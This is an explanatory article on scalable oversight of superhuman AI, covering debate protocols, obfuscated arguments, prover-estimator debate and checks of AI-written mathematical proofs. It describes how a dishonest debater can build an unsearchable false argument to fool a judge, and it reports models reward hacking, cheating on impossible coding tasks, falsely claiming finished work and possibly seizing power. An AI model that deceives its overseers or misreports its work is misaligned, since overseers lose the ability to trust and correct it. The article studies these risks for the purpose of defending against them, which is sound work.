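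Debate's success also depended on having problems with short final answers, a judge that could solve two-thirds of them alone, and a word limit that the researchers had found kept the game balanced. They could see without an answer key that the critic's responses were getting longer and that it was winning almost every time. But they needed the key to confirm that the judge was still reliable after they had fixed both faults. Kenton and colleagues accept that persuasive nonsense may be much harder to spot in subjects without a clear right answer.

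They also point out that their judge and solver have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman system. They reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the resemblance is realistic. This reasonably defends the experiment as a test of one generation overseeing the next, but it doesn't show how many generations the method would keep working for, or whether it would work if neither debater could find the flaw in an argument.

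One of their smaller experiments, in which they trained the critic using the answer key, is less encouraging. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

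## Could some failures appear only above human level?

In the training experiments, researchers had an answer key, so they could tell when a system had learned to fool its judge. Geoffrey Irving expects people to lose that advantage as AI passes human level, and he thinks oversight could then fail in ways that no current model has shown. He said this in the 80,000 Hours interview that Reed recorded on 29 June 2026. By then, Irving had co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

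### The shift that Irving expects

Irving told 80,000 Hours that all the evidence of models behaving reasonably well comes from training them while they were still subhuman in many ways. People could mostly tell good work from bad, so they could correct the training when it went wrong. He counts the models' good behavior as slight positive evidence about superhuman systems, but he thinks everything could change suddenly once people no longer understand what the systems are doing.

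A failure could appear only above human level even if the system improves smoothly. Suppose a coding model gets slightly better every month, and its reviewers find every fault in its programs until, one month, the faults become too subtle for them to spot. From then on, training rewards the model for writing programs with hidden faults.

Researchers have already seen this on a small scale, when the model in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment overtook its judge. But they can't study abilities that no current model has. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, whereas current models falter after a couple of turns. A superintelligent system wouldn't have this problem, so Irving is confident that current experiments aren't testing the right conditions. He gave no figures, and models will presumably learn to argue for longer. Until they do, experiments can't reveal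 a dishonest tactic that takes, say, fifty turns.

### An argument with one hidden error

In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater, Bob, won by picking the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong. He could do that because he could count the primes himself. If he knew that Alice was wrong but not where, he wouldn't know which half to pick.

Alice presents a company's accounts, which have 1,024 entries and show a profit. One entry is wrong, and correcting it would turn the profit into a loss. Bob has audited hundreds of similar companies and is sure this one is losing money, but he can't explain his reasons to a judge who has never read a balance sheet. Alice also knows that the profit is false, but she copied the figures from a careless clerk and has no idea which one is wrong.

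The judge can check an entry by visiting a warehouse, but she only has time for ten visits. Alice divides the accounts in half and asks Bob which half he disputes. Bob can only guess, and if he guesses at every division, he has a 1-in-1,024 chance of ending up at the entry with the error. If the judge checks ten entries at random instead, she has about a 1% chance of finding it. Alice can also ask why Bob can't point to the error if there is one. Irving recalls this as the way a liar could answer the objection.

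Now suppose every entry is right and Bob is lying when he says there must be an error somewhere. The judge hears the same two speeches. Her ten checks all come out clean, but they would also come out clean 99% of the time with the false accounts. If she started out undecided, her confidence in the accounts should rise from 50% to 50.2%. She would have to check 973 entries to have a 95% chance of catching a single error.

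*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls Alice's tactic an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is invalid because of a few flawed steps, but it is too long to search, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater, here Bob, must also be unable to convince the judge that the argument is suspicious. Otherwise, he might win by explaining that even good auditors often can't find errors in accounts like these.

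Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument for any false conclusion in formal logic. The liar picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and argues for two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true, the conclusion follows. Because the conclusion is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The liar can then defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

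The method for ordinary language is looser. The liar picks a point that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough repetitions, either the liar is defending something true or the argument contains enough false assumptions to easily support the false answer.

Extra intelligence doesn't necessarily help the honest debater. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime even when nobody has a practical way of finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are no factors in the lower part of the possible range and none in the upper part. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number, and widely used encryption depends on that being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't expect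 this particular example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They worry more about dishonest arguments that look like honest ones.

### Physics problems and human debaters

Barnes and Christiano's debaters were people arguing about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track. The judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning, and to get at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges were therefore careful but worse at the task than the debaters, which is the kind of ability gap debate is supposed to close.

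The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided precise answers, the team required them to state definite claims and to argue about one of those claims in the next round. When a debater made ambiguous statements and later chose the most convenient meaning, the team let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and so couldn't adjust the answers to fit what came later. The team then encountered obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

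As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build these arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Distrusting long arguments didn't help, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 points each when less than half finished. At the end of some branches, the honest and dishonest debaters disagreed by only a few percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point to side with the honest one.

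This evidence shows that the tactic exists, but not how often it would succeed. Barnes hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear that liars needed the tactic in ordinary free-form debates, where they had simpler ways to cause confusion.

Irving says researchers first found the problem in experiments. Barnes and Christiano's history differs slightly. They say Irving and others had warned years earlier that honest play might require too much computation, and the experiments then showed that people arguing in plain English could often create this situation deliberately. In either case, a small study without any AI debaters exposed a weakness in a plan for supervising superhuman AI.

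Human debaters could expose this problem because they can sustain an argument and are better at physics than the judge, but still can't check a long chain of reasoning in full. A model that loses track of the argument after two turns can't build or defend such a chain, so debates between current models could succeed thousands of times without anyone encountering the problem.

A superhuman system could encounter the obfuscated arguments problem in debate, because its abilities will also have limits. The original PSPACE result for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with limited debaters, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has the resources to verify. Irving thinks the problem could affect any scalable oversight method, including those in which a model judges answers against written principles, when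 people can no longer supervise reliably.

### A debate in which nobody has to find the error

One remedy is to make Alice write out a complete argument, with every step simple enough for a person to judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when its own computation is short. Debate was attractive because the judge had to look at only a small part of the argument.

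*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that keep this advantage. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses one part, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and divides that part in turn. In the last round, human judgement settles the small claim that remains.

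Bob no longer has to find the error in Alice's false accounts, because she has to find a mistake in his estimates. When she halves the accounts, he can say that there is one error, equally likely to be in either half. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she can't gain by calling his estimate too high or too low. The same happens at each later division. By the last round, Bob is giving a single entry a 1-in-1,024 chance of being wrong. The judge checks it, almost certainly finds that it is right, and Bob loses almost nothing.

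The rules score Alice in each round before the last:

reward = r^k × a × (m − p)

Here p is the probability Bob has already given the claim under discussion. The value of m comes from randomly drawing each part of the argument as true or false, using Bob's new estimates as the probabilities. It is 1 if the result supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Alice sets a to 1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right. The stakes rise as the debate proceeds because k counts down and r is less than 1.

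Suppose Bob calls a claim 90% likely, but his estimates for its parts imply only 40%. If Alice says 90% is too high, she can expect to win 0.5 × r^k, and Bob can expect to lose the same amount. In the last round, the human judgement replaces m. Because the stakes rise, an honest Alice who catches Bob late can win back more than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on nearly all questions, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that, for any fixed Alice, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than she has can hold her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

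### When does the guarantee apply?

The minimum reward depends on Alice being able to divide the question into parts she can answer. An experienced physicist may be right to trust a feeling that one approach to a problem will turn out messy, but the protocol doesn't help if she can't break that feeling down into claims a layperson could check.

The division must also be stable. Suppose each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The division is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

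Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If someone picked that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly change, so ρ is 4. In the accounts, a 1-in-1,024 chance of error in each entry can make the total certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,024 if Alice divides the accounts into single entries at once.

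Alice can therefore lose even when every entry in the accounts is right, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each one. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument from a false one when both are this fragile, so it rejects both. This is safer than accepting both, but it leaves part of Barnes and Christiano's problem unsolved, because they wanted a judge who could accept the honest argument.

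Fragile arguments also take more debates to train on. Developers need roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 32 debates if ρ is 2 but 100,000 if ρ is 10. Each division must also have few parts, because the computing power Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that machine-checkable proofs could handle precise mathematical claims, leaving this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

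The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Constructing him requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. Because the construction repeatedly uses Alice's abilities, it fits a debate between two copies of a model better than one in which Alice can do things that Bob can't. Guan and Hou's attempt to train a related protocol, mentioned earlier, ran into misaligned incentives.

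Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in a July 2026 revision that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, sketched a safety case based on debate, which would combine theory and experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider their protocol a contribution to the theory, but say that the full sketch still has many gaps.

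One open question is whether training makes real models behave like the players in the theorem. Another is how reliable the human judgement at the end is. If people consistently overrate a certain kind of claim, a clever Alice could steer every debate towards it. Alice might also hide information in the wording of her smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want protocols that deal with both problems.

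The guarantee also holds only on average. It gives Alice a reason to answer correctly overall, but doesn't ensure that the judge is right about any particular question. That may be enough for training a system to answer ordinary questions, but a safety case also needs protection against rare, catastrophic failures.

A year after the paper first appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

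### What can stand in for the missing evidence?

Researchers can't test oversight on a superhuman system until one exists, and Irving wants to know beforehand what to expect. He describes three substitutes for such a test, which he calls ways of "buying the future".

AI companies mostly experiment on the strongest models they have. These experiments show whether a method works with real training data and software, and they expose faults that people probably would not have predicted. They can't reveal a failure that depends on longer arguments than the models can sustain, or one that begins only when nobody can check the work. A failure in these experiments is therefore more informative than a success. Irving treats reward hacking as one of these informative failures. Companies have tried very hard to remove it, but the models they release still do it, even though people can often recognise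 it.

Researchers can also design a small experiment around a single obstacle they expect to matter later. They can put the judge at a real disadvantage, keep the answer key, and compare two sets of rules under the same conditions. Barnes and Christiano's work shows how much this can achieve without a powerful model. But if one set of rules works, researchers have learned only that it handles this obstacle. Barnes's team fixed several other problems before it reached one it couldn't fix.

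Irving suggests another small experiment, on how training can lead to good or bad behaviour. Researchers would train a small model along many branching paths, save perhaps a thousand versions, and map the points where training can go either way. They could then test which algorithms steer training towards good outcomes. The map might also reveal signs that training is about to lead to bad behaviour, but large models might branch at different points or for different reasons.

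Researchers can study oversight mathematically, without a model to experiment on. Engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without tracking its atoms, and Irving hopes for a similarly general theory of systems that think fast and have a large stock of good heuristics. With such a theory, researchers could prove that one oversight method fails where another works, years before anyone could run the experiment. He says nobody can yet prove that a scalable oversight method would work reliably even in a toy version of this setting.

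The usefulness of the prover–estimator theorem depends on its assumptions that arguments are stable and that people judge the final claims accurately. The theorem can't show whether these assumptions hold in practice, for example in medicine or software, so experiments have to test them. Current models may be able to help with some of these tests. For example, researchers could measure how often an expert's argument still holds after they remove a few randomly chosen pieces of evidence.

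Irving wants ideas to move between the three, for instance from a proof to a small experiment and then to a company's training system. He has a stake in the argument, since Resolution has committed heavily to theoretical work, which he says companies hardly do. But the history of obfuscated arguments supports him. Theory raised a general worry, experiments with people showed how to exploit it, and further theory produced a partial remedy that now needs testing.

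### Will the problems show up in time?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, is much more optimistic than Irving, but not because current models behave well. He told 80,000 Hours that he first became worried because superhuman models would be hard to oversee when people struggle to follow their arguments. Current systems mostly don't raise that problem, so he thinks success in aligning them "isn't really that much evidence" about it.

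Shah expects researchers to foresee many of the problems. They can study the difficulty of oversight in advance, make some progress and revise their methods as models improve. He accepts that methods developed on AI that couldn't take control from people will at some point have to work on AI that could, and that a system might behave well until it reached that point. But he considers this step much smaller than the one from Google's Gemini 3 to superintelligence. He also thinks amplified oversight could scale to powerful AI, although he expects surprises.

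Shah's view depends partly on progress being gradual. In interview excerpts from December 2025 that Wiblin published, he called an unexpected jump in capability from one model to the next "pretty unlikely". He was less confident about behaviour, because small changes late in training can greatly change how readily a model misbehaves.

Gradual progress would help, but developers also need to notice when a method has stopped working. The coding reviewers in the earlier example had the chance to adapt but would not have noticed when they needed to.

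Irving thinks developers will notice failures of capability much more reliably than failures of alignment. He recalls that DeepMind once trained a version of AlphaGo, its Go program, that seemed superhuman in games against itself and its predecessors, but a human then beat it easily. The developers fixed the problem, and the next version beat the human. Suppose flawed oversight spoils 20% of superhuman models. Users will eventually complain about a model that the flaw has made weak, and its developers can try again, but they may not get another attempt if the flaw has made a model willing to seize power.

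Shah doesn't think poor oversight would by default produce a model that wants to take over the world. Companies train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so he expects a model trained with faulty rewards to learn to cheat on that timescale. Wanting to take over the world would require much longer-term goals. Irving rejects this argument because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, and a model that can correct its own errors might be able to string them together.

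Irving's reply shows that short training tasks may not limit what a model can do, but not that the model would acquire the long-term goal, which is the part Shah doubts. Shah also concedes that deception learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones, and says only that people shouldn't expect this by default.

### Could good behaviour carry over by itself?

If good behaviour generalises well enough, people may not have to judge everything that a superhuman system does. Irving says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and his co-author on the 2018 debate proposal, held this view when they both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei believed that developers could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to continue. Irving disagreed, and the two sketched out their disagreement on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019.

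This is one side's memory of an old conversation, and Amodei might describe his view differently. "AI safety via debate", which he co-wrote, says that human judgement can fail as a training method when a task is too complicated for people to judge directly, so he presumably didn't think that scale made oversight unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour generalises broadly. In one experiment that Irving describes, researchers trained a model on code with security holes, and it began to express admiration for dictators. He also says OpenAI has since found that the effects of training on good behaviour spread in a similar way. This is probably because models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together, so training one trait shifts others.

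Irving considers this one of the main reasons for hope, despite the racist poems Sparrow wrote. If developers understood these links between traits, they might be able to preserve them as a system becomes superhuman. But heavy training could disturb the links, and a superhuman system's traits can't simply be copied from human writing, because no human has written from that position.

He thinks companies are relying on their models' good character, on models that help supervise other models, and on close monitoring. He suggests this plan might work even with today's algorithms if a perfectly behaved superintelligence could go back in time and supervise its predecessors. In reality, earlier, weaker models have to supervise later ones. Small errors could shrink from one model to the next if a mostly good model tends to correct its own training, or grow if it tends to exploit that training.

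Nobody knows which of these will happen, and a system that behaved well would look much the same as one that had learned to seem good. Even if Amodei's reported view is right, developers would still have to confirm it when they can no longer judge the system's work, and that is also a scalable oversight problem.

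## What has been learned where AI work already exceeds its checkers?

Researchers have usually studied oversight by creating a gap between judge and system, for example by hiding a story from the judge. Mathematicians faced a real gap in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies announced solutions to problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Some of the proofs were too long or obscure for those specialists to follow.

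Oversight experiments could use real gaps between AI systems and their checkers instead of artificial ones, if somebody eventually found out which answers were right. That took a day for some mathematical proofs, but it may take years for AI safety research, and waiting for the answer may be dangerous.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that came largely from a model it had not released. They cover 372 groups of related results in algebra, geometry, theoretical computer science and other fields. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to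 have solved special cases of another 27%.

The proofs were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost $100 to $1,000.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

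Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts were found to be faulty, but this is weak evidence that the rest are sound, because people hadn't had time to read them carefully. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

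An unreadable proof can still be correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help people judge how far to trust it. For example, if the model had claimed to solve 1,000 of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI had discarded 628 of those solutions after finding faults, the published collection might be nearly flawless, but the model would have been right at most 37% of the times it claimed success.

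### What Lean checks

Many of the manuscripts come with a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean precisely enough for a program to check every step against fixed rules of logic. The program doesn't have to find the proof or follow the idea behind it, and confident prose has no effect on it. About 42% of the main results had a complete Lean proof when OpenAI published them, and roughly 216 did not.

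Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "for every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n." Anyone can prove this by choosing 4 for both p and q. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" condition is false, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. The correct version is that there are numbers p and q that are both prime *and* add up to n.

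The same kind of mistake can be much harder to spot in a definition. A theorem about fluids may depend on a definition of smooth motion, which depends on further definitions, and an error in any of them could make the theorem easier than the real problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

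The Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September a solution to a problem about fluids, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. The company published a paper arguing that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

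If so, the theorem is true, but Lean hasn't checked the argument in the paper. A mathematician who found a mistake in the paper wouldn't have refuted the theorem.

### How long did it take to check the claims?

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof is meant to show that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another prize problem. A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. There is also a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which the committee said it did "not claim to fully understand".

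Ten days after that, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run the code through several proof-checking programs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. This assumes that the code states the hypothesis correctly, which other mathematicians can check fairly easily because the hypothesis is short.

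| Claim | What people checked | Who checked it | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the 722 manuscripts | the argument, which failed | OpenAI or outside experts | 1 |
| Riemann Hypothesis | every step of the Lean proof | independent mathematicians, using several programs | 1 |
| Yang–Mills theory | whether the Lean code matched the problem | five physicists | 15 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | whether the Lean proof matched the paper | Hansen's team | 28 |

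Conventional review by mathematicians is much slower than checking by computer. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it when a computer finished checking Alpöge's 17 million lines.

Writing the formal version can take less time than finding the solution. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify it. But these are famous problems, and many people wanted to know whether the solutions were right. It may be a long time before anyone compares the Lean statement of an obscure result among the 722 with the original problem.

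The Yang–Mills proof seems to count as superhuman work. Five physicists chosen to assess the proof accepted it because a computer had checked it, without fully understanding the written argument.

But the gap may be smaller than this suggests, because the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On that view, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work, following an approach people had already found. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, where no such approach exists, is probably far from solved.

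### Did an oversight method succeed?

Formal verification succeeded in these cases. They provide little evidence about debate or assisted rating, because nobody had to decide which of two arguments was more convincing. If the five physicists had heard two models argue about the written proof and recorded a verdict before seeing the Lean check, their verdict would have been evidence about debate.

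The cases support one idea behind debate, that people can responsibly accept work they don't understand if they check a small part of it and have good reason to trust the rest. The physicists compared a formal statement with a problem, and Lean checked the million lines that followed. It checks every step, so nobody has to know where an error might be. In debate, the judge also settles one small point, but an opponent has to find the right point first.

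*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person could get similar assurance by questioning a model. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails and accepting it after enough have passed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers.

Suppose a model multiplies two 100-by-100 tables of numbers, A and B, and presents the result C. Recomputing the product directly takes a million multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quicker test. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the answer with C times r. This takes at most 30,000 multiplications. If C is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five independent tests at most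 1 time in 32.

People make mistakes when checking, so more checking isn't always better. If a person makes a mistake in 2% of tests, and each mistake leads them to reject a correct claim, that claim survives five tests about 90% of the time but ten tests only about 82%. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate how many checks are enough to catch false claims without rejecting too many true ones. Their theorems depend on knowing how often a check can miss a false claim and how often the person will make a mistake.

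The test is powerful because an error in one entry of C shows up in at least half of all possible tests. Errors in most work are harder to catch this way. If a conference schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one at random finds the problem only 0.5% of the time. For an argument in history or safety research, there may be no test with a known chance of exposing an error.

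### What if the system is very persuasive?

A protocol that ends with a human verdict relies on the judge to resist bad arguments. Earlier experiments gave reasons to doubt that judges can. In one, consultants who became more persuasive made a model judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Si and colleagues could detect these mistakes because they knew which claims were true.

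Outside an experiment, a judge who feels convinced may have no way to tell whether she was informed or manipulated. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help, because the model's answers can influence what she asks next. If she suspects a problem in one part of a schedule, the model could distract her by mentioning something interesting in another part. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by requiring some of the checks to be chosen at random, with a probability fixed before each round, so the model can't influence which ones are chosen even if it steers the rest of the conversation.

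In their protocol, explanations may help the judge decide where to look, but only passed checks count as evidence. This would protect her from a very persuasive system on tasks that have suitable checks. On other tasks, she would have to rely on her own impression of the argument, which a persuasive system can influence.

The protocol has not been tested with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of the defences.

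### Alignment research has no equivalent of Lean

AI companies also want AI agents to do alignment research. The task Anthropic gave its automated researchers had an answer key, so anyone could see that the agents outperformed people.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Britain's AI Security Institute that included Geoffrey Irving, argues that much of alignment research isn't like this. It borrows the researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

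Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though hardly anyone can define precisely what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more capable model. People can't directly measure whether such a model is safe, because they can't put it in a position to do serious harm. They have to test something else, such as honesty in conversation, and then judge how relevant the result is to safety.

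Scored work also involves judgements like this. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the result. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so the name could reveal to the model what it is being tested for. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer used to human mistakes might not look for it.

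They expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's for other reasons as well. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that reviewers notice, as also happens when systems train against a weak judge. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read. Eventually, people may be unable to follow a sound argument that a superhuman system is safe.

Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Testers know that any claim of success on an impossible task is false, but they have no equivalent check when an agent says that its experiments show a new model to be safe.

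Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. They acknowledge that many of the current errors are relatively easy to catch and that human researchers make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them, and the delay harmed nobody. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after its developer has deployed it.

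### Many safety tests with one shared flaw

Each study could be correct within its scope, and the studies together could still lead to a badly overconfident conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues call the final conclusion an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming.

Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. They run five tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The model passes all five. If the tests fail independently, a scheming model would do this only 0.03% of the time (0.2^5), so the developers should now put the chance of scheming at about 0.008%.

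Suppose there is also a 10% chance that all five tests share a flaw that makes them useless, such as a file name that reveals that it is a test. A scheming model would then pass all five at least 10% of the time. After five clean results, the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.4%, roughly 300 times higher than the first estimate. Another hundred tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the possible shared flaw.

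Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share flaws, as juries of copies of one model did. In a small example of how errors spread, one wrong sign invalidated three of the withdrawn mathematics manuscripts. People could trace which manuscripts relied on the faulty one, but it's much harder to trace an assumption that a thousand agents absorbed from their training data.

Bowkis and colleagues think debate may not solve this, because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. An opponent could help by pointing out that all five tests rely on the same file name. But the judge would still have to estimate how likely other shared flaws are, and an opponent built from the same model might not know about them either.

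### Recording verdicts now and scoring them later

Researchers could use mathematics to test oversight methods on work that is currently too hard for people to judge. OpenAI has said that it will add more Lean proofs to its collection as it obtains them. Researchers could ask overseers to judge the manuscripts that don't have a Lean proof yet, then score the verdicts once the truth is known.

1. Researchers save a copy of each manuscript, because OpenAI keeps correcting them.
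2. They randomly assign mathematicians from neighbouring fields to read a manuscript alone, with a model's criticisms, or with a debate between two models.
3. Each reader estimates how likely it is that the theorem is true and, separately, how likely it is that the written argument proves it.
4. Somebody independent keeps the dated estimates until a formal proof, a counterexample or an acknowledged error settles the matter.

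In the Navier–Stokes case, a Lean proof could show that the theorem is true even if the manuscript's argument is wrong, so in the third step readers need to check both the theorem and the argument.

Researchers could score each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, counting a true theorem as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the theorem is true and 0.81 if it is false. But if 95% of the theorems are true, someone who knows no mathematics and always says 95% will average about 0.05, which looks excellent. The study should therefore focus on how often readers catch the false theorems.

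There may be too few wrong results for such a test. If 5% of the roughly 216 results without Lean proofs are wrong, there are only about 11. To tell reliably whether a critic raises the share of errors that readers catch from 50% to 70%, researchers would need around 90 independent judgements of wrong results from readers with the critic and another 90 from readers without it. Having many people read the same 11 results would only partly help, because they would probably miss the same errors. Researchers could plant extra errors, as OpenAI did with code, but people would have to invent them.

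The order in which answers arrive could also mislead researchers. Lean proofs will appear only for true theorems, so if researchers scored only those, the readers who accept proofs most readily would score highest. Results that nobody manages to formalise may be wrong or just long. Researchers would need to set a deadline in advance and report how many cases were still open when it passed.

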